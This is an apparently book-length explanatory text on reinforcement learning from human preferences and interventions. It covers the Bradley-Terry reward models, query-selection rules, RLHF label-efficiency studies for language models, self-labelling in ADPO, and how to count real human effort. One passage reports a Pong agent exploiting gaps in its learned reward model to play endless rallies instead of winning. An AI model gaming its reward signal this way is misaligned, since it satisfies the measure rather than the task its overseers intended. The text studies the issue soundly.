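The reward model is a network that predicts a reward for each step of a clip. Let R_1 and R_2 be the totals of these predicted rewards over clip 1 and clip 2. Most methods convert them into a prediction of the person's choice with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

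P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R_1) / [exp(R_1) + exp(R_2)]

If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88, and if they are equal, it is 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

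Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual answers more probable. The loss for each answer is

loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the person's answer)

If clip 1 has a total of 3 and clip 2 has a total of 1, the loss is 0.13 when the person picks clip 1 and 2.13 when they pick clip 2, so choosing clip 2 changes the network much more. If the person calls the clips equally good, the loss is the average of the two, 1.13, and training pulls the totals closer together.

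People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 · P + 0.05. If the clips' predicted total rewards differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the loss is 3 instead of 10, so a single mistake affects the reward model less.

### Choosing the next pair

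A recording of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 possible pairs, far more than anyone could compare. Choosing pairs at random needs no calculation. The main alternatives score each candidate pair and ask a person to compare the pairs with the highest scores.

Ensemble disagreement trains several reward models and measures the variance of their predicted probabilities. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses a simpler version that counts votes: if a share *p* of the models favours clip 1, the disagreement is p(1 − p). Entropy measures how close a prediction is to an even split:

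entropy = −P · log P − (1 − P) · log(1 − P)

Expected information gain is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The same calculation gives the epistemic part of the uncertainty with dropout, but here it is applied to a person's answer instead of an agent's action.

Suppose three reward models score two pairs of clips.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
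|---|---|---|
| Model 1: totals for clips 1 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Model 2: totals for clips 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Model 3: totals for clips 1 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Probabilities that clip 1 wins | 0.88, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.13 | 0 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Expected information gain | 0.30 | 0 |

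Disagreement and information gain both favour pair A, while entropy favours pair B. If the three models were equally credible beforehand and the person prefers clip 1 in pair A, the credibility of model 2 falls from 33% to 6%. No answer about pair B can change the models' credibility, because all three rate its clips as equally good and predict a 50% chance that the person will choose either one.

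Entropy isn't always this misleading. Like a near-tie between Q-values, a prediction of 0.5 can also mean that the model has learned nothing about the clips yet, in which case a human's answer is useful.

None of these scores measures whether the answer would improve the agent's behaviour. For example, Pair A might show two ways of falling over. The models give conflicting predictions about which is worse, but the answer no longer helps an agent that has learned to walk.

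### How much selection helped in the first experiments

Christiano and colleagues made comparisons practical for deep reinforcement learning. Their agent practised continuously while contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, and the system updated the reward model as the answers arrived. Each answer took a contractor three to five seconds, so 700 answers took roughly 35 to 60 minutes. With 700 answers, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on eight simulated control tasks. With 5,500 answers per Atari game, agents learned substantially on most games but matched those trained on the true reward on only some.

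The system drew ten times as many random pairs as it needed and asked about those on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues then tested asking about random pairs instead. A program gave the answers, 700 for each control task and 5,500 for each game. They report that selecting by disagreement made the results worse in some tasks. They call this method a crude approximation and say it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, citing Krueger and colleagues.

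The timing of the questions had a clearer effect than the choice of pairs. If all the questions came at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task, and the agent exploited the gaps. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had no answers about such rallies because the agent didn't yet play that way when the questions were asked.

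The reward model learned more from each answer when the clips were longer, but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

The paper estimates that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage of the time. Selection that removed a third of the questions would have saved $12 per game. The paper observes that, because the two costs were so close, further savings in human answers were already worth little. Raters with specialist knowledge would cost more, so each answer avoided would save more.

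Experiments with programmed answers tend to underestimate the human work needed. In the control tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as programmed ones to equally useful. In the games, a set of human answers was often about as useful as a set of programmed answers 40% smaller. Contractors made errors, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven rates. In the game Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. But in a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than programmed ones. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help the agent learn the task.

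### The B-Pref benchmark

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a standard set of tests for learning from comparisons, with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Programs with access to the true reward act as the teachers, and most of them imitate a human weakness. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others skip pairs in which both clips are poor or mark close pairs as ties.

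The agent used PEBBLE. In this method, the agent practises reaching as many different states as possible before it asks the human any questions, because clips of an untrained agent moving at random look so alike that comparing them gives little information. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward for all the agent's earlier experience, so the old experience remains useful.

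Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs on one task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, with ten runs per condition and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 questions. Ensemble disagreement and entropy both did better than random choice. They also tested coverage sampling, which picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another. This should reduce near-duplicate questions within a batch of 100, but it did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Adding coverage sampling to disagreement or entropy did not improve results.

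The uncertain pairs were often close calls. When the teacher could declare a tie, it did so more often for pairs chosen by disagreement or entropy than for other pairs, yet the robot learned to walk better from those pairs. A tie carries information if the reward model expected a clear winner. On this task, agents also learned more from teachers that could declare ties or skip pairs than from one that always had to name a winner.

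Wrong answers were a bigger problem. The agents learned fairly efficiently from teachers that were always right, but often performed poorly with the teacher that made mistakes and the one that chose partly at random. People are most likely to get close pairs wrong, so a rule that selects those pairs could lose some of its advantage with a real person.

Lee and colleagues also varied when they asked the questions. Asking about twice as many in the first session, or half as many, made little difference on most tasks. By contrast, when people advise the agent on actions, few schedules do better than asking early. Training a reward model requires answers about the agent's current behavior, and asking every question at the start, as in the Pong experiment, doesn't provide them.

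Ensemble disagreement has since become a common default. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in every experiment because of the method's results in B-Pref, which the paper describes as reliably the best. The B-Pref results are a reasonable starting point, but they come from one simulated robot, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary between tasks.

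### When selection has room to help

The benefit of selecting questions also depends on how many answers the reward model already has. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested this on recorded movements of a simulated running robot, with no further practice while the reward model was learning. Training started with randomly chosen questions, then added ten more in each round. When it started with 50 questions, choosing the later ones by ensemble disagreement gave a score of 41.6, compared with 34.2 for choosing them at random.

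The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 starting questions. The paper suggests that 25 answers are too few to make the ensemble's disagreement informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model. If that is right, selecting pairs by disagreement helps most between these two points, when the disagreement is informative but the reward model still needs improvement. A builder could start with random pairs and switch to selecting by disagreement only once the ensemble predicts new answers better than chance.

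*LEMUR* (2026), a more recent paper on learning from several teachers who want different things, compared random pairs of clips with the most uncertain pairs, measured by entropy, from a pool ten times as large. With the same number of questions, the uncertain pairs gave only slightly better performance. Random pairs achieved most of the possible return without the extra computation. How much behaviour each question covered made a much larger difference than which clips it covered.

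That result holds for a fixed number of questions, not a fixed amount of human time. If a builder doubles the clips from two seconds to four, the reward model learns more from each answer, but the person has to watch for longer, and Christiano and colleagues found that the model learns less per frame from longer clips. Whether the person saves any time depends on how much of the time per answer is spent watching rather than getting oriented and deciding.

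### Two minutes per question

Choosing which comparisons to ask for matters more when each one takes a long time. For example, someone testing a wearable robot has to walk in it for a while before they can say whether they prefer a new setting. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) study this problem in simulation and assume each comparison takes two minutes.

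The robot has adjustable settings, and each setting leads to measurable outcomes for the user, such as the energy they spend. The user's preferences depend on these outcomes. The system learns one model of how the settings affect this user's outcomes and another of how much the user cares about each outcome, since both are unknown at the start. In every round, the user tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one.

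Choosing the question with the highest expected information gain, which the paper calls mutual information, has a weakness here. The system may want to compare two particular outcomes but not know which setting would produce them. The new rule, Boundary Lookahead, therefore considers what each question would do for both models:

1. It collects settings for which the system can't yet tell whether the user would prefer them to the current one.
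2. For each possible question, it predicts the outcome and the user's answer.
3. It updates both models as if that had happened.
4. It calculates how much less uncertain the system would then be about the settings from step 1, and asks the question that reduces this uncertainty most.

Park and Collins measured how many questions each rule needed before the system predicted a user's preferences with no more than 10% error. They used 30 simulated users, each with eight relevant outcomes. The last column converts the number of questions to hours, at two minutes per question.

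| Rule | Questions | Hours per user |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 |

Compared with random choice, Boundary Lookahead saved about 18 hours and mutual information about 13. Even with the best rule, one person would have to spend nearly 14 hours testing settings, which few users would accept.

The number of questions depends heavily on how fine the distinctions must be. The 10% target applied to a mixture of easy and hard pairs. When the test left out the pairs the user would find hardest to tell apart, Boundary Lookahead needed only about 50 questions, or less than two hours, so somebody who only wants a comfortable setting may not need the other 360 questions.

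Mutual information did worse than random choice on the easiest pairs, where the user liked one option much more than the other. It also lost its advantage as the number of relevant outcomes grew, and with the largest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins think it tends to select combinations of outcomes about which the system has almost no data. The system's guesses differ widely there, so every question looks informative, but the system learns little about the settings a user would normally encounter. Random questions cover the whole range more evenly. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage in both tests.

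Better prediction didn't always lead to a better final choice. After 1,000 questions, the system picked the setting it expected the user to like most. When it could choose any setting, Boundary Lookahead and mutual information did about equally well. Boundary Lookahead did better when new restrictions ruled out some settings, as might happen if the user moved to a different device. The 18-hour saving therefore applies to learning the user's general preferences, and someone who needs one good setting for one device might save less.

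Noise in the measurements and answers meant that every rule needed more questions, but it also increased the relative advantage of choosing questions well. A reward model that only adds up the outcomes with fixed weights never reached the 10% target, because the simulated users' preferences were more complicated. Leaving out an outcome that users cared about did much more harm than including an irrelevant one. No real users took part, and with real users there would be no true reward to check the 10% target against.

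### Choosing which answers to compare

The same method trains language models to give answers that people prefer. A rater picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and each choice is usually called a label. Training may need tens of thousands of labels, so a rule that reduces this number could save a lot of work.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. The model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. A simulator then chose between them, using a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on real human preferences. It chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so when given the same pair twice, it picked the same response only about 62% of the time. This randomness stands in for disagreement between raters.

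The experiment compared four rules. Passive selection takes two responses at random. Boltzmann selection favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty. Infomax picks the pair on which an ensemble of ten reward models disagrees most. Double Thompson sampling draws one of the ten reward models at random and takes the response it scores highest. It then keeps drawing models until one scores a different response highest, and pairs the two responses.

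Suppose three reward models score four responses.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The variance of the predicted probabilities is 0.13 for R against S and 0.05 for P against Q, so infomax selects R and S for the human to compare. But all three models rank both below P and Q, so the answer can't help identify the best response. This is the same kind of mistake as asking about rewards in a corridor that every route passes through. Double Thompson sampling selects P and Q, because each is ranked first by at least one model.

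The results fit this explanation. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which was the best rule overall. Passive selection needed 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. The win rate is the average probability that the simulator prefers the new system's response to one from the original Gemini Nano. The results are averages over five runs.

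Some of this gain may come from asking people to compare good responses rather than from measuring uncertainty. The final system writes 100 responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward, so its reward model must distinguish excellent responses from good ones, but passive selection mostly collects comparisons of ordinary responses. Boltzmann selection also concentrates on high-scoring responses but did worse than double Thompson sampling, which suggests that the uncertainty estimates also helped.

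### The same idea with a larger model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, again trained on real human preferences, supplied the labels. This time the language model itself learned from the reward model, instead of only picking the best of many responses.

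The paper's method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that ordinary training reached with 200,000. According to the paper, earlier studies of active selection for language models had reported two- to fivefold savings on narrower sets of prompts.

The tenfold saving can't be attributed to choosing better pairs alone, because ordinary training also differed in when it collected labels. It collected them all on responses from the original model, then trained the reward model and finally the language model. The new method updated both models after every 64 labels, so later questions were about responses from an improved model. Christiano and colleagues had found the same advantage in spreading questions over training.

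One condition in the experiment separates the two effects. The language model still updated after every 64 labels, but the two responses for each prompt were drawn at random from the 16 it had written. The full method instead chose the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. Both versions clearly outperformed ordinary training, and the full method did best. Selection therefore appears to help, but it accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

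In one of the paper's examples of this selection, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair was two responses that both called it positive in slightly different words, so choosing between them could teach the model nothing. The most informative pair contrasted "positive" with "neutral". Random choice will often produce near-identical pairs when a model tends to repeat itself.

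This selection rule is essentially infomax, which had fallen behind in the 2024 experiment. It may have done better this time because the responses came from the latest version of the language model. As that model improves, it writes fewer poor responses, so infomax would waste fewer questions on them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in labels, with one million achieving the same result as one billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to their results and extended it, for ordinary training, to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested. Small errors in the fitted curve become very large over that range, and only the tenfold reduction has experimental support.

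### Letting the model answer the easy questions

The two Google experiments asked one question about every prompt and reduced the total by reaching the target sooner. Another approach is to skip the questions whose answers the model can already predict. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, do this with a method called ADPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO treats the language model as its own reward model by measuring how much more probable a response has become since training began:

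r(response) = β · [log π(response) − log π_start(response)]

Here π is the current model, π_start is the model before preference training, and β is a constant. For each pair, ADPO calculates the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is below a threshold, ADPO requests a label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction. The main experiment used a threshold of 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means that ADPO requested a label only when the model's prediction had a probability below 0.82.

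Ji and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 62,000 pairs of responses. The labels came from an existing dataset that the paper describes as human preferences, and the system revealed a label only when the method queried it. The score is the average over six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
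|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ask when unsure, skip the rest | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| Ask when unsure, model labels the rest (ADPO) | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO scored higher than ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, and the remaining 26,000 added only 0.06. Stopping it early would have saved nearly as many labels without measuring uncertainty, and with almost no loss of accuracy.

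The table also shows that when the system asked about uncertain pairs and ignored the others, it scored slightly below ordinary DPO, despite using more labels than the version that stopped early. Choosing the uncertain pairs therefore gave no benefit by itself. The improvement appeared only when the model also trained on its own labels for the other 30,000 pairs.

Most of that improvement came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO scored 45.5 on it and full DPO scored 41.9. On the other five tests, ADPO's average was about 0.3 points lower than full DPO's. It did better on two and worse on three, including mathematics. Ji and colleagues think overfitting or unstable training might explain the weaker results.

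The threshold controls how the work is divided between the raters and the model.

| Threshold | Model must be this sure to answer | Labels used | Average score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 58.12 | 20.4 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 58.59 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 59.01 | 28.5 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 58.80 | 29.3 |

With 24,000 labels, the model scored about as well as ordinary DPO with 35,700. With 16,000, the average fell and the mathematics score dropped to 20.4, below the model's 27.9 before any preference training. Someone looking only at the average could miss the drop in mathematics.

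With self-labelling, a model that is sure of a wrong answer trains on that answer and becomes surer of it, and no person sees the pair. At a threshold of 1.5, up to 18% of the model's own labels, or about 5,500 of the 30,000, could be wrong even if its stated confidence were perfectly accurate. An overconfident model would make more errors. A builder can check for these errors by sending people a small random sample of the pairs the model labelled and comparing their answers with the model's.

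### From labels to hours

The three language-model experiments report savings that look similar but compare different things.

| Study | Source of labels | Labels with selection | Labels for the comparison method | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulator | About 3,000 | 30,000 | Focus on high-scoring responses |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator | Under 20,000 | 200,000 | Continuous updating of both models |
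| Ji and colleagues | Existing dataset | 32,000 | 62,000 | Model's own labels on 30,000 pairs |

No one answered questions during any of these experiments, so they measured the savings in labels, not human time. If a rater needed one minute to read and compare two responses, 200,000 labels would take about 3,300 hours and 20,000 would take about 330. This tenfold saving in time would hold only if the selected pairs took no longer to judge than random ones.

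Selected pairs probably take longer to compare because they are harder. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the system asked for labels on 32,000 hard pairs and skipped 30,000 easy ones, which reduced the number of labels by 48%. If a hard pair takes a rater twice as long as an easy one, skipping the easy pairs reduces the rater's time by only 32%.

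## Checking whether a reported saving is real

A claim that selective querying needs "half the human effort" can be right about the number of questions and wrong about the person's time. It can also depend on which accuracy the researchers picked for the comparison, on a weak baseline or on a lucky training run. Six checks catch most of these problems:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy, then at an equal query budget.
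2. Include agents that ask at random and agents that ask early.
3. Plot accuracy against effort instead of giving one point.
4. Count all the human work, including demonstrations, calibration labels, threshold tuning and watching.
5. Train each method several times and report intervals.
6. Replace the programmed teacher with people.

### Comparing whole curves

The accuracies in this table are invented.

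| Answers used | Constant help | Random asking | Selective querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| 200 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 400 | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| 800 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Reaching 80% accuracy takes 400 human answers with constant help and 200 with selective querying, a saving of half. Reaching 90% takes 800 with either method, so there is no saving. Asking at random reaches 80% after about 250 answers, so about 150 of the 200 answers saved come from asking less often and only about 50 from choosing when to ask. In the cube-picking experiment, random asking accounted for the whole saving.

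An agent that asks a human less often takes more steps in its environment to collect the same number of answers. A reported saving in human answers should therefore come with the number of steps, or with a total cost that includes them.

The curve should start at zero answers, because sometimes the agent needs no more help. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, paid crowd workers to label 3,000 texts from each of three datasets and tested eight ways of choosing what to label. The task was text classification rather than reinforcement learning, but it also involved choosing which items to send to a person. On a set of news articles, when training started with 500 correct labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat however many labels the workers added. It rose only when training started with 50 or 100.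 With the larger start, someone could have reported a huge saving in labels for any method. The three best methods on this dataset did not differ significantly from picking both the articles and the workers at random.

### Counting all the human time

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack while a person stood ready to take over. Q-OIL gives the robot a small bonus for the steps in which the person was in control, so that it explores similar actions. The person took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the comparison method, a reduction of 53%. But the share of steps under human control fell by only 28%, from 25.2% to 18.1%, because the takeovers were longer with Q-OIL. Neither figure includes the work of watching both runs throughout and putting the bottle and backpack back between attempts.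 The robot trained with Q-OIL learned the task better, completing it in 50% of 30 test attempts, compared with none for the comparison method.

Counting labels can be just as misleading. In *Cost-Sensitive Active Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2018), the time needed to label one brain scan varied by a factor of about a thousand, so ten slow scans could take longer than a thousand quick ones. The researchers used only 61 timed examples to predict labelling time from the length of the outline the labeller had to draw and the number of separate regions. Someone building a system that asks humans for answers could time a similar number of answers before estimating a saving.

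Agents that ask when uncertain tend to send people the cases that take longer to label. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that rules for choosing what to label favour difficult and ambiguous items. It adds that the rules may rank differently depending on how cost is measured, and that actual annotation time is probably the best measure. In *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of photographs of animals that look alike, labelling the images a model was most uncertain about gave higher accuracy than labelling the same number of random images, but people took almost a second longer on average to label the images chosen for uncertainty.

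A worked example with invented numbers shows how these costs can cancel a saving. Suppose both methods reach the same accuracy. Constant help uses 1,000 answers of 8 seconds each. Selective querying uses 500 harder answers of 12 seconds each, plus 300 labels of 8 seconds each for calibration and for tuning the threshold:

constant help: 1,000 · 8 = 8,000 seconds

selective querying: 500 · 12 + 300 · 8 = 8,400 seconds

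The number of queries during training falls by 50%, but total human time rises by 5%. The two methods would take the same human time if calibration and tuning needed 250 labels instead of 300, or if the harder answers took 11.2 seconds each.

The result also depends on how the person works. If each of the 500 questions interrupts other work and adds 10 seconds of switching, selective querying takes 13,400 seconds. If the questions arrive in ten batches of 50, it takes 8,500 seconds. Constant help would take longer than 8,000 seconds if the person also had to wait and watch between answers.

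Some of the calibration work only has to be done once. If two training runs use the same 300 labels, selective querying takes 14,400 seconds and constant help takes 16,000, a saving of 10%. Over many runs the saving approaches 25%, as long as the labels stay valid. A change of robot, task or teacher may invalidate them.

### Repeating the training runs

Suppose constant help needs 900, 1,000 and 1,100 answers to reach the target accuracy in three runs, and selective querying needs 350, 500 and 650. The average saving is 500 answers, or half, with a 95% confidence interval of about 190 to 810. The true saving could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths. Runs that never reach the target also belong in the report, because leaving them out makes an unreliable method appear to need fewer answers than it does.

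A study with eight people has only eight examples of how people differ, even if each person answers 1,000 questions. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that researchers often evaluate these methods with only a few people and can mistake chance for a real effect. That paper instead used a programmed teacher, with settings for how often it gave feedback and how much of the feedback was random. This makes many runs practical, but the results depend on how closely the program resembles a person.

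### What changes when people answer

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested the same alert rule with simulated users and with real ones. A robot explored unfamiliar ground and sent an alert to ask a person where to go next. One version of the rule used fixed thresholds, such as moving less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The other used past missions to learn when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and when help was likely to be useful. The simulated users always responded at once. Twenty people then supervised a physical four-legged robot for ten minutes under each condition, while also checking the labels of objects it had detected.

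The table shows the change in each average when the learned rule replaced the thresholds.

| | Simulated experts | Simulated novices | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | +17% | +14% | +14% |
| Area explored per alert | +154% | +255% | +47% |
| Recovery time after an alert | −59% | −59% | −21% |

The gain in explored area carried over to people, but the other gains shrank, and the change in recovery time was no longer statistically significant. With people, recovery time includes the time they take to notice the alert and respond. This delay doesn't explain the whole gap, because the robot, the terrain and the typical difficulty also differed.

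The learned rule reduced the number of alerts from 17.0 to 10.7 per session. The share of alerts that led to an intervention and measurable progress rose from 47% to 63%. Participants reported the highest workload when watching without any alerts, with an average score of 51.5 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 43.8 for threshold alerts and 39.5 for learned alerts. Some participants described the alerts as reminders to return to the robot. Testing the same number of alerts at random times would have shown how much the timing added.

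The learned rule also relied on earlier human work, because Jiang and colleagues built its simulated users from a study of 27 people. A full count of the human effort would include that study.

These sessions provide little evidence about fatigue or about people who are seldom called. Ten or more alerts in ten minutes keep a person involved, but someone called once an hour may have forgotten what the robot was doing. ThriftyDAgger's user study used similarly short sessions. Jiang and colleagues note that frequent requests can cause alert fatigue and that infrequent ones can leave the person unaware of the robot's situation. A longer trial should record response times and errors hour by hour. Including a few questions with known answers would detect lapses of attention, but if they made up 5% of all questions, they would add about 5% to the work.

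Even experienced people give imperfect help. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely as they supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. They used a trained program to estimate how far the arm was from finishing before and after each takeover. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. By the program's estimate, an average corrective action left the arm needing 3.2 times as many steps as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. The program's estimates may be less reliable in the awkward positions where people take over, but a teacher that always supplies the best action is clearly unrealistic.

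People usually stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress, not after a single bad action. This matters because the simulated teacher's rule for taking over changed which learning method appeared best. HG-DAgger looked better when the teacher took over after a poor action, and HIL-SERL looked better when it took over at random. Teegavarapu and colleagues then wrote a teacher that takes over with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and with another probability otherwise. Experiments with this teacher ranked six methods in the same order as experiments with four real people on two tasks. The teacher was much worse at predicting individual takeovers. It caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct.

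A programmed teacher can be harder to learn from than a person. In a Pac-Man experiment reported in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents did better with a real person than with a program that gave advice on the same early schedule. The program gave clearly bad feedback in some states, and a person could approve of several good strategies. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017), the programmed teacher's random errors included repeatedly telling the agent to walk into a wall, which few people would do.

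People also stop giving feedback for reasons that a simulated teacher must be programmed to imitate. *Human AI interaction loop training* (2020) describes teachers who stop praising an agent once it acts correctly, and whose reaction times depend on their knowledge and on how ambiguous the action is. An agent that interprets silence as disapproval could then unlearn what it does well. A simulated teacher also never gets frustrated with the agent or confused by its actions, as *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) points out, so testing with one can't show whether people would tolerate the method.

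People improve with practice, so when each participant in a study tries two methods, the second has an advantage. *BlenDAgger* (2026) balanced the order of its two methods across the 14 non-experts in its workload study. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used recorded robot behaviour, so every operator saw the same events up to the moment they stepped in. Using recordings separates differences between people from differences between runs, but it can't measure how the robot learns from the help.

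### Learning from badly timed takeovers

Some methods learn from when a person takes over. RLIF, for example, penalizes what the robot did just before each takeover, on the assumption that the person stepped in because the robot had done something wrong. This works poorly if people react late or inconsistently.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people time their interventions by showing two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asking when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. On a robot that takes ten steps a second, a 3.3-second difference shifts the penalty by 33 steps, possibly onto a good action.

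GAINS still subtracts 1 for the step before a takeover and adds 10 for completing the task. But it learns a range of possible returns for each action, rather than a single average. It then compares several actions and picks the one whose lower returns have the highest average. Suppose pushing a box quickly leads to returns of −1, 5, 9 and 9 with equal probability, and pushing it slowly leads to 4, 5, 5 and 6. The quick push has the higher overall average, 5.5 against 5. But over the lower half of the returns, the slow push averages 4.5 and the quick one 2, so the robot pushes slowly. This way, it avoids actions that sometimes prompt a takeover, even if the person's timing varies.

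The tests covered four simulated tasks: picking up a cube, opening a cabinet, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. People decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrective movements. GAINS clearly outperformed the alternatives on the boxes and the rope, with a 94% success rate on the boxes. On the two easier tasks, a method that mostly imitates good actions did about as well, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the program's reliable corrections. When they disturbed the robot during these tasks, GAINS recovered and finished in 80% of trials on average.

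In two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, people chose when to intervene and supplied the movements. GAINS reached a success rate above 90% within 35 to 60 minutes and finished the tasks faster than the human demonstrations. RLIF did poorly with the plug, probably because the operator couldn't see well enough to intervene at the right moment. Each result is an average of three runs, and each success rate on the physical robots covers only the latest ten attempts of a run, so one extra success changes a run's rate by ten percentage points.

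The experiments show that GAINS can learn from real human timing, but not that it does better because it handles inconsistent timing. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare consistent with inconsistent operators. On the box task, success fell by 13.4% when the robot carried out actions sampled directly from its policy without first comparing the lower part of their returns, and by 30.7% without an adjustment that helps the robot learn from the large, rare reward for success. Zhang and colleagues also used GAINS to train the programs that gave corrections in the box and rope tasks, the two simulations where it had its clearest lead. All the methods received those corrections, but they may have suited GAINS best.

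Late in training on the simulated tasks, GAINS needed fewer human-controlled steps than the other methods. But its operator still has to watch for trouble, and each physical task began with 20 demonstrations, so anyone checking the saving should count the time spent on monitoring and demonstrations as well as the takeover time.

### Getting better answers, and what it costs

The most direct way to reduce wrong answers is to ask several people the same question. If each is right 75% of the time on a two-way choice and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. A third person needs to answer only when the first two disagree, so this takes 2.4 answers per question on average. If each person is right only 56% of the time, the majority is right just 59% of the time.

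Totakura and colleagues found that asking several workers about the same text tended to work better than looking for the single best worker. They set higher prices for more accurate workers and gave every method the same budget, so the benefit remained after accounting for the cost of the extra answers. However, they based the prices on the workers' accuracy rankings rather than real wages, and no method was best on all three datasets.

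Having several people label the same item doesn't correct mistakes they share. The ten workers averaged 74% accuracy on the news articles. If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no article that all ten got wrong, but they all got 89 of the 3,000 wrong. Some of those 89 may have been ambiguous or have had a wrong official label, but asking an eleventh person would probably not have helped.

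Modelling the teacher's errors costs less human time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, let the teacher call two robot movements "about equal". Their model includes a smallest noticeable difference, δ. If R_1 and R_2 are the rewards of the two movements, then

P(first preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R_2 − R_1)]

P(about equal) = [exp(2δ) − 1] · P(first preferred) · P(second preferred)

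With δ = 1 and equal rewards, the probabilities are 27% for each movement and 46% for "about equal". If the first movement's reward is higher by 2, they become 73% for the first, 5% for the second and 22% for "about equal". The robot can therefore learn something from an "about equal" answer. In simulations, this option also reduced wrong answers. The builder still needs data from real teachers to set δ. A model of random mistakes, like those in B-Pref, also can't correct for a person who is consistently wrong.

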